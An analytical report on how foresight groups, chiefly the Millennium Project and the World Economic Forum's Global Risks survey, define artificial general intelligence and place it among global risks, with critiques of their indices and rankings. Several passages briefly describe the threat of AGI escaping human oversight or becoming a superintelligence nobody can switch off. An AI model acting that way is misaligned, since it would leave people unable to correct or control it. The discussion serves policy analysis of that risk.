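# Artificial general intelligence among global risks in the work of foresight groups

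## What do foresight groups do, and what do they mean by artificial general intelligence?

Foresight is the organised study of several possible futures to inform present decisions. Governments, companies and international bodies use it for questions on which past data give little guidance. In recent years, foresight groups have discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI) alongside cyber crime, war, climate change and other dangers that cross borders. AGI is, roughly, AI that can handle unfamiliar problems across many fields at least as well as people can. The groups disagree about how much weight it deserves among these dangers and when it might arrive, partly because people use the term to mean different things.

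### Foresight and forecasting

Foresight groups describe different ways the future could unfold, whereas forecasters give a probability or a date for a defined event. A forecaster might estimate the probability that AGI arrives by 2035, and after 2035 anyone can compare that estimate with what happened. A foresight group might instead write three scenarios in which AGI arrives by 2035. In one, a single company develops AGI first and keeps it secret. In another, governments license a few systems under a treaty. In the third, AGI emerges from the interaction of many systems that nobody owns. The group does not assign probabilities to these scenarios, and it has not failed if none of them happens.

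Policymakers can use such accounts to check whether a law or a budget would still make sense in each future, which is the purpose that the think tank CFG gives for its five scenarios in *The future of AI*. The World Economic Forum similarly describes the challenge for policymakers as "not prediction, but preparation" in its summary of a May 2026 paper on AGI timelines, listed on the page of its *Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence*. The summary recommends "no-regrets" actions, meaning steps worth taking no matter when AGI arrives.

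A scenario cannot turn out wrong in the way a forecast can, so it is harder to tell good foresight from bad. Scenarios are also hard to keep separate from forecasts in practice. Nobody can prepare for everything, so a group that urges governments to prepare for AGI in particular has already made some judgement about how likely it is.

### The groups and their funders

Participatory futures networks gather judgements from many people in many countries. The Millennium Project, a non-profit think tank in Washington that the futurist Jerome Glenn co-founded in 1996, has the longest programme of work on AGI. The Millennium Project (2026) counts more than 70 "Nodes", groups of institutions and individuals mostly organised by country, and more than 4,500 experts who have taken part in its research. Much of that research uses the Delphi method, a survey in which experts see one another's answers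 and can revise their own. The World Futures Studies Federation, an association of futures scholars and practitioners, is also a participatory network but has closer ties to universities.

The Millennium Project's *AGI Background* (2024) lists Google, UNESCO, the Organization of American States, the Dubai Future Foundation and the Future of Life Institute among the organisation's sponsors and in-kind supporters, without separating cash from help in kind. The Dubai foundation and the Future of Life Institute paid for the first phase of the AGI study, according to the Project's *Future AI* (2026). Google, which is trying to build AGI, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, both have a stake in the subject. The Project's intended readers are people who make, advise on or explain regulation. It also offers confidential briefings and scenario workshops to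 governments, international organisations and foundations, according to its *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*.

The Club of Rome is a membership body of scientists, economists, business people and former politicians, whose best-known publication is *The Limits to Growth* (1972). It relies on grants and donations and writes for policymakers and the wider public. The Club does not necessarily hold the views it publishes. Glenn's article *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence*, which it published in 2025, carries a notice attributing the views to the author and not to the Club or its members.

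Survey publishers ask a large panel the same questions at regular intervals and publish the rankings. The World Economic Forum, the Geneva foundation that runs the annual Davos meeting, gets most of its income from large companies and addresses business leaders and governments. Its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 1,300 experts from business, universities, governments, international organisations and civil society, conducted between 12 August and 22 September 2025. The Forum also takes advice on the report from a board that includes people from Zurich Insurance Group, the insurance broker Marsh, Oxfam and several universities. Separately, the Forum's council on AGI published five papers between October 2025 and July 2026, which give the council's opinions rather than survey results.

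Government foresight units, such as Policy Horizons Canada and Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, are funded by taxpayers and write first for ministers and officials. Other parts of government run foresight exercises too. In spring 2025 Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a workshop on AI and national security. Its report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, concludes that governments must prepare for a full range of developments, including the possibility of AGI or something beyond it within five years. The organisers drew this conclusion, which the participants' employers did not endorse.

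Some people work with more than one of these groups. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, co-chairs the Forum's council, sat on the expert panel on AGI that Glenn chaired for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, and co-wrote one of the definitions below. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, sat on the same panel and co-wrote the same definition. When two of these groups agree about AGI, their agreement may therefore count for less than it would if the groups were independent.

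### Narrow, general and superintelligent AI

The Millennium Project sorts AI into three kinds, most fully in *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024). Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) covers tools with limited purposes, including systems for cancer diagnosis and driving, and generative AI that answers questions and writes software. AGI, which the Millennium Project believed did not yet exist in April 2024, would take on novel problems across many fields. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would set its own goals and act outside human control, in ways people could not understand.

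In his Club of Rome article, Glenn explains the scheme by comparing AI to a child growing up. ANI is like a young child whose parents choose its clothes and bedtime, AGI is like a teenager over whom they have partial control, and ASI is like an adult. The categories therefore differ in how much control people have over the AI as well as in its ability. Glenn reasons that, just as parents who hope to raise a good adult have to pay attention as the child becomes a teenager, anyone who hopes to shape ASI has to start with the transition from ANI to AGI. But the comparison depends on two disputed assumptions, that AGI will grow into ASI and that human control will end when it does.

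Classifying generative AI as "narrow" is unusual. Aguilera Briones (2026) notes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme places leading language models at its first level, "Emerging AGI". The choice of label affects whether current AI policy is seen as covering AGI. In its 2024 background sheet, the Millennium Project said that the EU AI Act, the UN General Assembly's resolution on AI and the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 governments signed, all deal with ANI, not AGI. Someone using DeepMind's labels could reply that rules for today's general-purpose models already cover the first stage of AGI. By November 2025 Glenn himself drew the line less sharply, placing AI agents, programs that use tools to carry out long tasks, in a "grey area" between narrow and general.

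### Three definitions applied to one agent

In 2024, the Millennium Project defined AGI as a general-purpose system that can "learn, edit its code, and act autonomously" and can approach unfamiliar problems with strategies as good as people's or better. It gave the example of a system that receives an objective, queries data sources, phones people and rewrites its own code to gain abilities it lacks.

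Autonomy is an old requirement for AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), traces the term from its first use in 1997 to a 2007 book co-edited by Ben Goertzel, in which AGI required "autonomous self-control" and a degree of self-understanding. OpenAI also included autonomy in its 2018 charter, according to *AGI*, METR's overview of definitions. Neither the 1997 wording nor the 2007 wording includes editing code.

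Two years later, the Millennium Project's founder divided AGI into stages in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of slides for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly (Glenn, 2026). "Early AGI" equals or surpasses human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks, and Glenn adds that some people think it has already arrived by this definition. The ability to rewrite its own code and improve itself repeatedly, which was part of the 2024 definition of AGI, now belongs to "mid AGI". "Later AGI" is the passage to superintelligence. Statements by the Millennium Project that AGI is a few years off may therefore refer to different systems, depending on when they were made.

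Other researchers define AGI by performance alone. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, mathematics, hearing, speed and the storage of long-term memories, and weight each at 10%. The ten do not include autonomy or self-modification. A system must score 100% to count as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its GPT-5 57%, and both scored zero on storing long-term memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the scores, because strength in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. For example, a system with nine perfect scores and one zero would get 90%. This objection affects how close a system seems to AGI but not whether it qualifies, since a zero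 in any ability keeps the total below 100%.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a useful test case. When a user gives it a task, it reads and edits files, runs programs and directs subordinate agents until the task is finished. In *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, Presgraves (2026) graded it from public documentation as of May 2026, on a scale from 0 (inert without direct input) to 5 (sets and revises its own goals). During a task, it scored 4 for its use of tools and surroundings and 3 for forming goals. Between tasks, it scored 0 for both, and anything it did while idle followed schedules that users had set. Presgraves was the only rater and had developed the system that scored highest, so the exact scores deserve little trust. It is easier to accept that Claude Code is active during tasks and inactive between them, because this follows from how the product works.

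Whether Claude Code meets the 2024 definition depends on what "its code" means. Claude Code acts autonomously once it has an objective, which is all the autonomy the Millennium Project's own example requires. It can also edit software, which could include the scripts and instructions that surround its own model. During a task, however, it does not rewrite the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that its abilities depend on. If "its code" means the weights, Claude Code does not meet the definition. If the surrounding software is enough, a supporter could argue that it does, but the requirement to learn would still be a weak point, since Presgraves gave the agent only 1 out of 5 for carrying memory and identity from one session to the next.

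It is far easier to argue that the agent is "early AGI". Glenn does not specify how many tasks count as "diverse", or which humans set the standard. The agent qualifies if it is compared with an average adult on programming, summarising and mathematics, but not if it is compared with specialists in every field.

Claude Code has no published score under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, and the 57% is the score of a 2025 model that newer models have overtaken. Memory is the most likely obstacle. An agent can keep notes in files, but whether those notes count depends on what is being tested. Burnell and colleagues would assess the whole system with its built-in tools, though they concede that this is like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. Claude Code cannot qualify until someone runs the full set of tests.

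The same product can therefore count as AGI under Glenn's early definition but fail the performance test, while its status under the 2024 definition depends on what "code" means. Better performance alone would not resolve the disagreement. A system with a perfect score and frozen weights would be AGI for Hendrycks and colleagues but would fail the strict reading of the 2024 definition. A system that rewrote itself freely but could not process sound would meet that strict reading but would not be AGI for Hendrycks and colleagues.

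Aguilera Briones ran a similar exercise on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of five families of definition, only one, based on task performance, supported the claim. Hendrycks and colleagues' test did not support it, and definitions based on economic value were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. A single author chose and scored the definitions, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the result is more useful as an illustration of the problem than as a measurement of it.

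The right definition of AGI depends on the danger being considered. Performance matters most for AGI's effects on jobs or the balance of power between states, so RAND's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* uses a threshold of most economically useful cognitive work. Autonomy and self-modification matter a great deal for loss of control, where AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible and nobody can stop them. Loss of control is the Millennium Project's chief worry, which makes its 2024 wording understandable. Yet its web page on AGI governance describes AGI as matching or exceeding human performance across most cognitive domains, with no condition about code.

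### Global risk and existential risk

The World Economic Forum defines a global risk as a possible event or condition that would harm a significant proportion of the world's GDP, population or natural resources. This definition sets a threshold for the size of the harm but does not address whether the world would recover. The Forum's survey for 2026 covers 33 such risks.

Researchers on catastrophic risk use the term "existential risk" for a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A deep worldwide recession is a global risk but not an existential one, because economies recover. Fewer risks are existential but not global, since extinction would harm the whole population and so meet the Forum's definition too. One example would be a small group using advanced AI to make its rule over everyone permanent, while output, population and natural resources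 held up. Humanity would lose most of its prospects without the kind of damage included in the Forum's definition.

Public figures often use "existential" more loosely. Sputnik's *Guterres Names AI Control-Loss Among Current Existential Threats Facing Humanity* (2026) reports that in September 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as three existential threats. Inequality does grave harm in many countries, but it seems unlikely to permanently end humanity's prospects by itself.

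AGI can be a global risk or an existential one, depending on what goes wrong. Glenn lists existential risk as one of six catastrophic risks from AGI, alongside weapons of mass destruction and attacks on critical infrastructure. A cyberattack that used AGI to shut down power grids on several continents would be a global risk, but engineers could eventually restore power. An AGI that permanently escaped human oversight would be an existential risk, because people would have no chance to correct the failure.

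## Where does the Millennium Project put AGI among the world's challenges?

The Millennium Project has kept a list of 15 Global Challenges since the 1990s, and none of the 15 headings mentions AGI. The organisation discusses AGI under two of the challenges and in a separate chapter of *State of the Future*, the report that contains the list. The latest edition, *State of the Future 20.0* (September 2024), describes unregulated AGI as a threat to humanity's existence. It also includes an index of 29 statistics that points to a better world in 2035, but none of the statistics measures AGI.

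### How the list of challenges came about

The Millennium Project phrases each challenge as a question. The first is how the world can achieve sustainable development for all while dealing with climate change. The others concern clean water, population and resources, democracy, foresight and decision-making, information technology and AI, the gap between rich and poor, disease, education, conflict and weapons of mass destruction, the status of women, organised crime, energy, science and technology, and ethics in global decisions.

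According to The Millennium Project's *15 Global Challenges History*, the list began in 1996–97, when the Project asked an international panel of futurists, scholars and decision-makers which issues facing humanity were most important. Through a literature review, interviews and several Delphi rounds, it gathered 182 developments and condensed them into 15 issues. A year later it gathered 180 opportunities in the same way and condensed them into 15 as well, which it describes as a coincidence. It then merged the two lists into 15 challenges so that it could track the same items over time.

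Tracking the same challenges makes editions easier to compare but leaves little room for a new danger. The Millennium Project has reworded headings over the years but kept the number of challenges at 15, so AGI had to go under existing headings.

The Millennium Project's *15 Global Challenges* gives all the challenges equal importance. Glenn and Florescu (2017), in *State of the Future 19.1*, compared arguing about their order to arguing that the nervous system is more important than the respiratory system, since progress on one challenge makes the others easier. That reasonably describes how clean water and disease are connected, but the list cannot help a government with a limited budget choose between AGI and the other challenges.

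Between 2012 and 2017, a review panel for each challenge continuously updated the text on an online platform. The platform later broke down, and the Project has not found the money to replace it. For the 2024 edition, more than 30 experts reviewed drafts, the heads of the Nodes added regional material, more than 50 interns supplied data, and the Project used AI tools to refine the text. The Project credits the challenges to more than 4,000 experts. Florescu counted roughly 2,000 in *Long-term challenges for women as assessed by the Millennium Project* (2008). These are running totals since 1996, and many of the contributors may therefore never have considered AGI.

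### AI under three of the headings

The Millennium Project names AI in the heading of Challenge 6, which asks how information technology, AI, big data and cloud computing can "work for everyone". Although the question is about sharing a benefit, *Global Challenge 6* also describes a race to develop AGI and warns that many unregulated AGIs could evolve into a superintelligence unless people get the "initial conditions" right, meaning the state in which AGI starts out. It also suggests that if AGI arrives while the last few billion people are coming online, most of humanity could soon have access to an intelligence that keeps getting smarter.

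The first action it recommends is a special session of the UN General Assembly on AGI, leading to a treaty and an international agency to coordinate national systems. The second is national licensing of AI and AGI. Other actions on the list are far more modest, such as training people in cybersecurity and agreeing on repair standards for internet-connected devices.

Some of the supporting evidence is weak. The Project writes that investment in AGI will reach $200 billion by 2025 but gives no source, and the figure looks more like a forecast for AI in general. It cites Gato, a 2022 DeepMind model that could perform about 600 tasks, as a system beginning the transition from narrow to general AI. GPT-4 would have been a stronger example, and it had been out for more than a year by the time of the 2024 edition.

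The Millennium Project's *Global Challenge 14*, on how to accelerate scientific and technological breakthroughs, warns in one sentence that AGI could become an uncontrollable superintelligence, close to warnings about engineered organisms and self-replicating nanomachines. Yet it recommends a UN convention covering both narrow and general AI, and a UN agency, staffed by people and AI systems, with powers of enforcement. Under Challenge 6, however, the international agency would only coordinate what countries do. The Project does not reconcile the two proposals, although an agency with enforcement powers would require governments to give up much more authority.

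The Millennium Project's *Global Challenge 12*, on transnational organised crime, covers the rapid growth of cyber crime but does not mention AGI. It discusses AI only as a tool for the police, and recommends using DarkBERT, a language model trained on text from the dark web, against criminal groups.

### AGI in the 2024 report

*State of the Future 20.0* has about 500 pages in seven parts, which the Millennium Project summarises on its website. Part 1 contains the 15 challenges and Part 2 the index. Part 3 is about governing the transition from narrow AI to AGI and draws on the views of 55 AGI experts and a panel of 299 people who assessed possible regulations and governance models. Part 4 describes the world of 2045, including a day in lives greatly improved by AGI. Part 5 assesses five proposals by the UN Secretary-General for better use of foresight. Part 6 summarises World Futures Day,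 an annual 24-hour worldwide discussion. Part 7 describes how robots might be used in government, homes, the oceans and space in 2050, and is followed by policy recommendations.

AGI is therefore the main subject of two parts, while climate change and war have none to themselves. This is limited evidence that the Project gives AGI priority, because the contents of each edition depend heavily on which studies it has recently finished. A journal review of the previous edition, *State of the future V19 and the global futures system*, likened the report to an anthology. That edition, published in 2017, had chapters on counter-terrorism, which came out of a NATO workshop, and on the future of work. Neither subject has its own part in the 2024 edition, although terrorism and unemployment were still problems.

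The executive summary is better evidence because the Millennium Project had to choose what to emphasise in it. It writes that it is hard to be optimistic about global warming, future forms of AI, synthetic biology and strategic weapons unless the United States and China work together. It adds that a race for AGI and advanced quantum computing is partly replacing the nuclear arms race. It also writes that governing AGI "could be" the most difficult management problem humanity has ever faced, though in the press release for the same report, the Millennium Project (2024) wrote that it "is" the most difficult.

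### How the State of the Future Index works

The State of the Future Index, which Theodore Gordon developed for the Millennium Project in 2000–01, combines many statistics into one line on a graph to indicate whether life is getting better or worse. Gordon and colleagues explain in *Producing State of the Future Indexes Using the International Futures Model* (2011) that some conditions improve while others worsen, and the index puts the gains and losses into a single measure.

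To select the variables, a Delphi panel first picked more than a hundred indicators of progress on the 15 challenges. The Project then chose from those with at least twenty years of reliable data, according to BBVA OpenMind's *15 global challenges for the next decades*. From time to time, new panels review the selection. The Millennium Project's *2030 State of the Future Index* (2022) announced one such review, and the index to 2035 uses the same set of variables as the index to 2030. The Millennium Project's *State of the Future Index* lists them in four groups:

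| Group | Variables |
|---|---|
| Economy | Income per person; unemployment; extreme poverty; foreign direct investment; research and development spending |
| Health | Population growth; life expectancy; infant mortality; undernourishment; health spending per person; physicians per 1,000 people |
| Environment | Access to safe drinking water; freshwater per person; biocapacity (biologically productive land and water) per person; forest area; greenhouse gases in the atmosphere; energy used per dollar of output; share of energy from renewables |
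| Society and politics | Public-sector transparency and corruption; adult literacy; income share of the richest 10%; secondary school enrolment; patent applications; armed conflicts; terrorist incidents; refugees; countries rated free; women in parliaments; internet users |

For each variable, staff fit a curve to the past data and extend it to 2035. The Project requires the data to go back at least twice as far as the forecast goes forward. The computer model that Gordon and colleagues used could calculate values up to 2100, but they advised against forecasting more than about a decade ahead because the historical data did not go back far enough.

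Life expectancy and patent applications have different units, so they need a common scale before anyone can combine them. An expert panel estimates the best and worst values that each variable could plausibly reach. The usual way of turning such estimates into a scale is:

score = (value − worst) ÷ (best − worst)

Suppose the panel thinks life expectancy could be anywhere from 70 to 80 years, and the curve reaches 76. The score is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6. If the worst plausible unemployment rate is 10% and the best is 4%, a forecast of 7% scores 0.5. The panel also weights each variable by importance. If life expectancy counts twice as much as unemployment, the combined score is (2 × 0.6 + 0.5) ÷ 3, or about 0.57. (These numbers are invented.) A variable can score above 1, since some of the Project's curves are better than the panel's average "best" value.

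The Project acknowledges that the result depends on many judgements. It warns readers not to mistake the graph's precision for accuracy, and notes that progress in one area can hide losses in another. A single variable can also have a large effect. The 2017 index was projected to improve by 1.14% a year over the next decade, compared with 3.14% a year from 1990 to 2017, and Glenn and Florescu wrote that it would have looked considerably better if terrorism could be contained.

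### Why the index misses AGI

The variables closest to AGI are research spending, patents, internet use and unemployment. They might reflect some of its effects, but they don't measure the technology itself or how well people control it. If companies used increasingly autonomous AI to raise incomes and file more patents, the index would improve, even if those companies were also losing the ability to correct their systems.

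Adding a variable for AGI would be hard because such systems do not yet exist, so there is no twenty-year data series to fit a curve to. Researchers have long records of computing power and test scores, but a smooth curve through them would not show when a system could escape human control. The panel would also need to name a worst plausible value. If that value were human extinction, it would count in a weighted average as one bad score among 30, and better literacy and cleaner water could partly offset it.

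The COVID-19 pandemic illustrates how shocks affect the index. The Project calculated the index to 2030 from data that ended before the pandemic, and the index to 2035 from data that included it. The second outlook is worse, with dips in income, life expectancy and population growth in 2020–22. So the index reflected the pandemic only after it had happened. Yet the Project had warned of a possible pandemic in its 1997 report, according to *State of the Future 20.0*, a commentary by Abeyagoonasekera, one of the Project's senior fellows. If he is right, the written part of the report contained a warning that the index could not express. AGI would be harder to account for than pandemics, which have a long history from which to estimate their frequency and harm.

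The Project's Trend Impact Analysis could help. In this method, experts list events that could disrupt a trend, estimate how likely each event is and how much it would change the variable, and then adjust the curve. The Project has applied this to some versions of the index, including a national one for Azerbaijan. An analyst could treat AGI as such an event. If experts gave it a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 and thought it would raise unemployment by 10 percentage points, the expected unemployment rate would rise by 3 points. This is an average of two possible outcomes, a 10-point rise and no rise, and matches neither. The Project's published tests of the index to 2035 vary only emissions, energy efficiency and renewable energy.

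The index's 29 variables also don't include organised crime or information warfare, although the Project's 2024 press release cites the index as showing regression or stagnation in both.

### "Winning more than it is losing"

The executive summary of the 2024 report concludes from the index that humanity is "winning more than it is losing". Within a few paragraphs of this, it also states that thousands of unregulated AGIs, interacting and giving rise to superintelligence, would pose "an existential threat to humanity".

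The improving index and the warning about AGI are compatible, because past improvement does not rule out a serious future threat. The index summarises measurements of things that have already happened, and readers can check it against the data. The warning is an argument about systems that do not exist, and the summary neither gives a probability for the threat nor explains how interacting AGIs would produce a superintelligence. Because the index contains no information about AGI, it is neither a reason to dismiss the threat nor evidence for it.

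The Project qualifies its optimism, warning that the outcomes could be very serious where humanity is losing and that people cannot "rest on past successes". It said almost the same in 2017, when Glenn and Florescu wrote that "we are winning more than losing" but that the losses were very serious. Over the next seven years, the Project greatly changed its treatment of AGI but kept nearly the same overall verdict.

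### From a distant danger to a call for a treaty

The executive summary of the Millennium Project's *2008 State of the Future* called for the United States and China to cooperate on energy. The Project imagined the rest of the world, led by the EU, pressing the two countries into a joint research programme to turn around greenhouse gas emissions within ten years. By 2024, the Project wanted them to cooperate on future AI too.

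The Millennium Project was naming AGI as a danger by 2015–16. *2015-16 State of the Future*, a set of slides by Rejeski, Bezold and Glenn for that edition's launch in Washington, listed twelve future dangers. The third was that AGI "could evolve beyond our control in a destructive fashion". The list also included an asteroid strike and a weakening of the Earth's magnetic field over 500 years, so a place on it did not imply urgency. Most of the slides about AI dealt with jobs, reporting a survey that asked about 300 people how much unemployment new technology might cause by 2050. One question respondents raised was how to create initial conditions for AGI "so it evolves in a good way". None of the 15 challenge headings shown at the launch named AI, and Challenge 6 referred only to the "global convergence" of information and communications technologies.

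Glenn and Florescu devoted the third paragraph of their 2017 executive summary to AI, warning that AI and quantum computing could accelerate each other "beyond human control and understanding". They were much less certain about AGI, which they wrote "might not be possible", though some people expected it by 2030. They mentioned superintelligence only as something science fiction warned about. Only one of the nine actions under Challenge 6 addressed AI's future, a proposal to "explore elements" of a global agreement. It was listed fourth, after universal internet access and the security of connected devices.

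The next edition appeared in 2024. Its Challenge 6 had thirteen actions, three of which named AGI, and the UN special session and national licensing had moved to the top of the list. The heading had also changed, first to include "machine intelligence" in an earlier online version of the Millennium Project's *Global Challenge 6*, and then to include "artificial intelligence". The 2024 version still discusses what will happen to employment "if artificial general intelligence can be created", in almost the same words as in 2017, although by then the Project thought that AGI could arrive within the decade.

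The Project therefore began to treat AGI as a threat requiring its own system of governance at some point between 2017 and 2024. Its *Work/Technology 2050* (2019) opened with warnings from Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates about AI growing beyond human control, but its subject was still the future of work. The change is clear in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, Glenn's submission to the Global Digital Compact, which the UN adopted in September 2024. Glenn argued that even if countries agreed on the initial conditions for AGI, they would still need a global system to enforce them. ChatGPT appeared and the Project obtained funding for its AGI study during these years, but the publications do not show how much either contributed to the change.

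The Millennium Project has since moved AGI further from its list of challenges. In 2026 it published its AGI research as a separate 169-page book. A year earlier, Glenn had written an article for the journal *Horizons* titled "Why AGI Should be the World's Top Priority", which the Millennium Project announced under the softer headline "Why AGI Should be A Top Priority for the World". Glenn's title is hard to reconcile with a list of 15 equally important challenges. Either AGI belongs to Challenges 6 and 14, and part of those two outranks the other thirteen, or the list omits what its lead author considers the most critical issue of our time.

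## How do surveys of global risks rank AI, and do they measure AGI?

The Millennium Project treats its 15 challenges as equally important, but the World Economic Forum ranks global risks every year. In the survey for its 2026 report, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" came 30th of 33 risks over the next two years and 5th over the next ten. AGI is not one of the 33 risks. The AI category covers harms as different as job losses, battlefield errors and the loss of human control, and respondents give them a single score. The ranking is good evidence that respondents worry about AI in the long run, but it doesn't measure their concern about AGI specifically.

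### From answers to ranks

The World Economic Forum asked about three periods. For 2026, respondents picked the one risk out of 33 that they thought most likely to cause a worldwide crisis that year, and the Forum counted the picks. For the next two years and the next ten, respondents scored the severity of each risk from 1 (low) to 7 (high), and the Forum ranked the risks by their simple average scores.

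The second question asked respondents to estimate the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk, which they could understand in two ways. Someone who thinks an AI disaster is improbable but would be enormous could answer 7, for the harm it would do if it happened, or 2, for the harm they expect once they allow for its low probability. The Forum explains that severity should take account of effects on people, the economy and environmental resources worldwide, but it does not explain how to treat probability.

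The World Economic Forum calls its survey respondents experts, but they may include few experts on AI. It reports that 38% work in business, 24% in universities, 13% in civil society, 10% in government and 10% in international organisations. About 56% live in Europe or North America and only 6% in Eastern Asia. Just over half are 50 or older. The survey gives everyone's answers equal weight, regardless of how much they know about AI.

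The number of respondents also varies by question. The Forum received 1,564 responses and kept 1,302 after removing duplicates and those completed in less than two minutes. All 1,302 respondents chose the crisis they thought most likely in 2026, but only 1,105 scored the severity of at least one risk.

### The results for 2026

The World Economic Forum published these results for AI, cyber insecurity and some of the other dangers that foresight groups discuss:

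| Risk | Picked as likeliest crisis of 2026 | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoeconomic confrontation (sanctions, tariffs and similar measures) | 18% | 1 | 19 |
| State-based armed conflict | 14% | 5 | 12 |
| Extreme weather events | 8% | 4 | 1 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 7% | 2 | 4 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 4% | 30 | 5 |
| Cyber insecurity | 3% | 6 | 8 |
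| Infectious diseases | 1% | 27 | 22 |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 1% | 28 | 20 |

Looking ten years ahead, respondents ranked AI above war, pandemics and weapons of mass destruction, and below three environmental risks and misinformation. They ranked cyber insecurity more consistently, placing it in the top ten for both periods. Slightly more respondents picked AI than cyber insecurity as the most likely crisis of 2026, but because the percentages are rounded to whole numbers, the gap could be anywhere from 1 to 25 of the 1,302 respondents.

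AI rises 25 places between the two-year and ten-year rankings, more than any other risk. The World Economic Forum offers two explanations for its low two-year rank. Respondents may think that harm from AI is still relatively distant, or they may count it as part of more current risks, such as armed conflict and misinformation. The first explanation fits the results better. AI will overlap with war and misinformation in ten years too, so overlap alone would keep its rank low in both periods. Overlap could still explain some of the low two-year rank if respondents expect AI to do new kinds of harm later that fit none of the other categories.

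When the Forum asked about the general outlook in five areas, respondents were more optimistic about technology over the next ten years than about any other area. 32% expected technology to be calm or stable over the next two years, and 18% expected this over the next ten. Many respondents may therefore see AI as a serious danger within a field that they otherwise expect to go fairly well.

### How much a rank can hide

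Small differences in score can produce large differences in rank. On the World Economic Forum's chart, the average scores for all 33 risks fit within about three points of the seven-point scale, so neighbouring risks are typically about a tenth of a point apart. If individual scores for a risk have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is a guess, chance alone could move the average of 1,105 responses by about 0.09 points in either direction. That is enough to swap two neighbours. AI's jump of 25 places is far too large to be chance, but a change of one or two places from year to year means little.

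AI rises the most in rank, by 25 places, but biodiversity loss has the largest increase in average score. Biodiversity loss climbs 24 places, from 26th to 2nd.

An average also hides disagreement. Suppose every respondent scores one risk 4 out of 7, while half score another risk 1 and the other half score it 7. Both risks average 4, even though everyone considers the first a moderate problem and half consider the second as bad as the scale allows. A government would want to know which of these it was facing. The median would not help much, because it would also be 4 for both risks if the Forum followed the usual practice of averaging the two middle scores. The share of respondents who answered 6 or 7 would help, since it is 0% for the first risk and 50% for the second. The Forum has published figures of this kind before, noting in its 2025 report that 23% of respondents expressed the highest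 level of concern about pollution over ten years.

Disagreement could also explain why, in the 2026 results, AI ranked 8th when respondents picked the most likely crisis of the year but 30th for severity over a two-year period that includes 2026. Suppose that 4 people in 100 pick AI and score its severity 7, while the other 96 score it 3. AI then averages 3.16. If all 100 score inflation 4 and nobody picks it, inflation ranks above AI on severity but below it on picks. A small, alarmed minority can raise a risk's rank when each person has one vote but can barely change an average. The published ranks are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

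### Three years of the survey

AI's rank has hardly changed over the last three editions. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* (2024) ranked it 29th of 34 risks over a two-year horizon and 6th over ten years. The *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) again ranked it 6th over ten years. It ranked AI 31st over two years, and the Forum warned readers against complacency about such a fast-changing technology.

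AI's rise from 6th in 2025 to 5th in 2026 may not reflect greater concern about AI. Natural resource shortages fell from 4th to 6th over the same period, and misinformation rose from 5th to 4th. AI could have moved up with the same average score as before, or even a slightly lower one.

The periods move forward each year: "two years" meant until 2026 in the 2024 edition and means until 2028 in the latest one. Respondents have continued to place the danger from AI about the same number of years away. If they had expected serious harm at a fixed date, AI should have begun to climb the two-year ranking as that date approached. The latest responses date from August and September 2025, so events in 2026 could not have affected them.

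The one-vote question gives more reason to think that concern about AI has grown. In the World Economic Forum's results, AI rose from 13th in 2025, with no more than 2% of the picks, to 8th in 2026, with 4%. But one risk can gain votes only if others lose them. The share of respondents picking armed conflict fell from 23% to 14%, and the share picking extreme weather fell from 14% to 8%. A few of the people who stopped picking those risks may have moved to AI without becoming more worried about it.

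This comparison cannot go back to 2024 because respondents to that edition chose up to five risks from a separate list of 20, according to the World Economic Forum's notes on the 2025 survey. Cyber risk is even harder to compare because the Forum changed the category's name from "cyber insecurity" in 2024 to "cyber espionage and warfare" in 2025, then back to "cyber insecurity" in 2026. In the two-year ranking, it placed 5th in 2025 and 6th in 2026. The Forum says it restored the old name to make the risk clearer to respondents and that the basic concept has stayed broadly the same. However, someone worried about online fraud might have given the risk a lower score when it was labelled as espionage and warfare.

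### Business leaders asked about their own countries

The Forum also runs a separate survey of business leaders, in which AI ranks much higher as a two-year risk. Between March and June 2025, it asked more than 11,000 executives in 116 economies which five risks, from a list of 34, were most likely to pose the biggest threat to their own country in the next two years. AI came first in three countries, including Germany and Kuwait, and in the top five in 20. South-Eastern Asian countries ranked it 4th on average.

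These executives were looking about as far ahead as the experts who ranked AI 30th, but they have different jobs, and the Forum asked them about their own countries, not the world. An executive in Germany could reasonably fear that AI will disrupt the country's industries by 2027 without expecting a worldwide disaster. The executives also chose five risks instead of scoring all of them, which again favours a risk that alarms a minority. Quoting "30th" as the settled opinion of informed people on AI's near-term danger would therefore be a mistake.

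### What counts as an "adverse outcome" of AI

The World Economic Forum defines the AI category as "intended or unintended negative consequences of advances in AI and related technological capabilities". These capabilities include generative AI, and the consequences may fall on individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies. Unlike many of the other definitions, this one has no list of examples. Under it, a rejected loan application, a collapse in graduate employment and an AI system that nobody can switch off all count as adverse outcomes of AI.

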